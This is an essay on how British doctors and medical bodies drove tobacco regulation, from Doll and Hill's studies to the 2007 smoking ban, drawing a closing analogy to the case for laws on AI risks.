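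In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that lung cancer patients in London hospitals were much more likely to have been heavy smokers than other patients. The next year they wrote to the country's doctors to ask about their smoking habits, and about 40,000 replied. Over the following years, the smokers among them died of lung cancer far more often than the non-smokers. Doctors had both helped run this study and served as its subjects, and many of them stopped smoking.

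In its 1962 report *Smoking and Health*, the Royal College of Physicians, a professional body, used the evidence to call for higher taxes, limits on advertising, tighter control of sales to children and restrictions on smoking in public places. Britain banned cigarette advertisements on television in 1965. In 1971 the College founded the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health, which was still pressing for restrictions when England banned smoking in enclosed public places in 2007.

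Doctors' individual work with patients had a much smaller effect. A 2013 review led by Lindsay Stead estimated that if 2% to 3% of smokers would quit without help, brief advice from a doctor raises that figure by one to three percentage points. The advice is worth a few minutes of a doctor's time, but it reaches only people who visit a doctor. A tax raises the price for every smoker, and in rich countries a 10% price rise typically reduces consumption by about 4%.

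Doctors were only part of the reason for the laws. The Medical Research Council, a public body, helped to fund Doll and Hill's work, so the state had helped to produce the evidence that later changed its policy. The American Medical Association was on the other side for a time. In 1964 it accepted $10 million for research from tobacco companies and opposed warning labels on cigarette packets. A voluntary code and a weak law also helped to delay a stronger law. The tobacco industry adopted its own advertising code in 1964, in the hope of avoiding stricter rules, and the American labelling law of 1965 stopped states from requiring stronger warnings on packets.

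Still, the doctors' private efforts did not make people lose interest in regulation. The College warned of the danger and asked for laws in the same report, so readers could not easily mistake its advice to smokers for a complete solution. A hospital association that publishes guidance on AI agents could likewise list both the precautions it wants its members to take and the tests it wants the law to require of developers.

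The tobacco campaign was also slow. England banned smoking in enclosed public places 45 years after the College had asked for restrictions, and all that time doctors could point to a growing number of deaths. People who want laws against the worst AI risks hope to get them before those risks kill anyone, so they would have to make their case without that kind of evidence.
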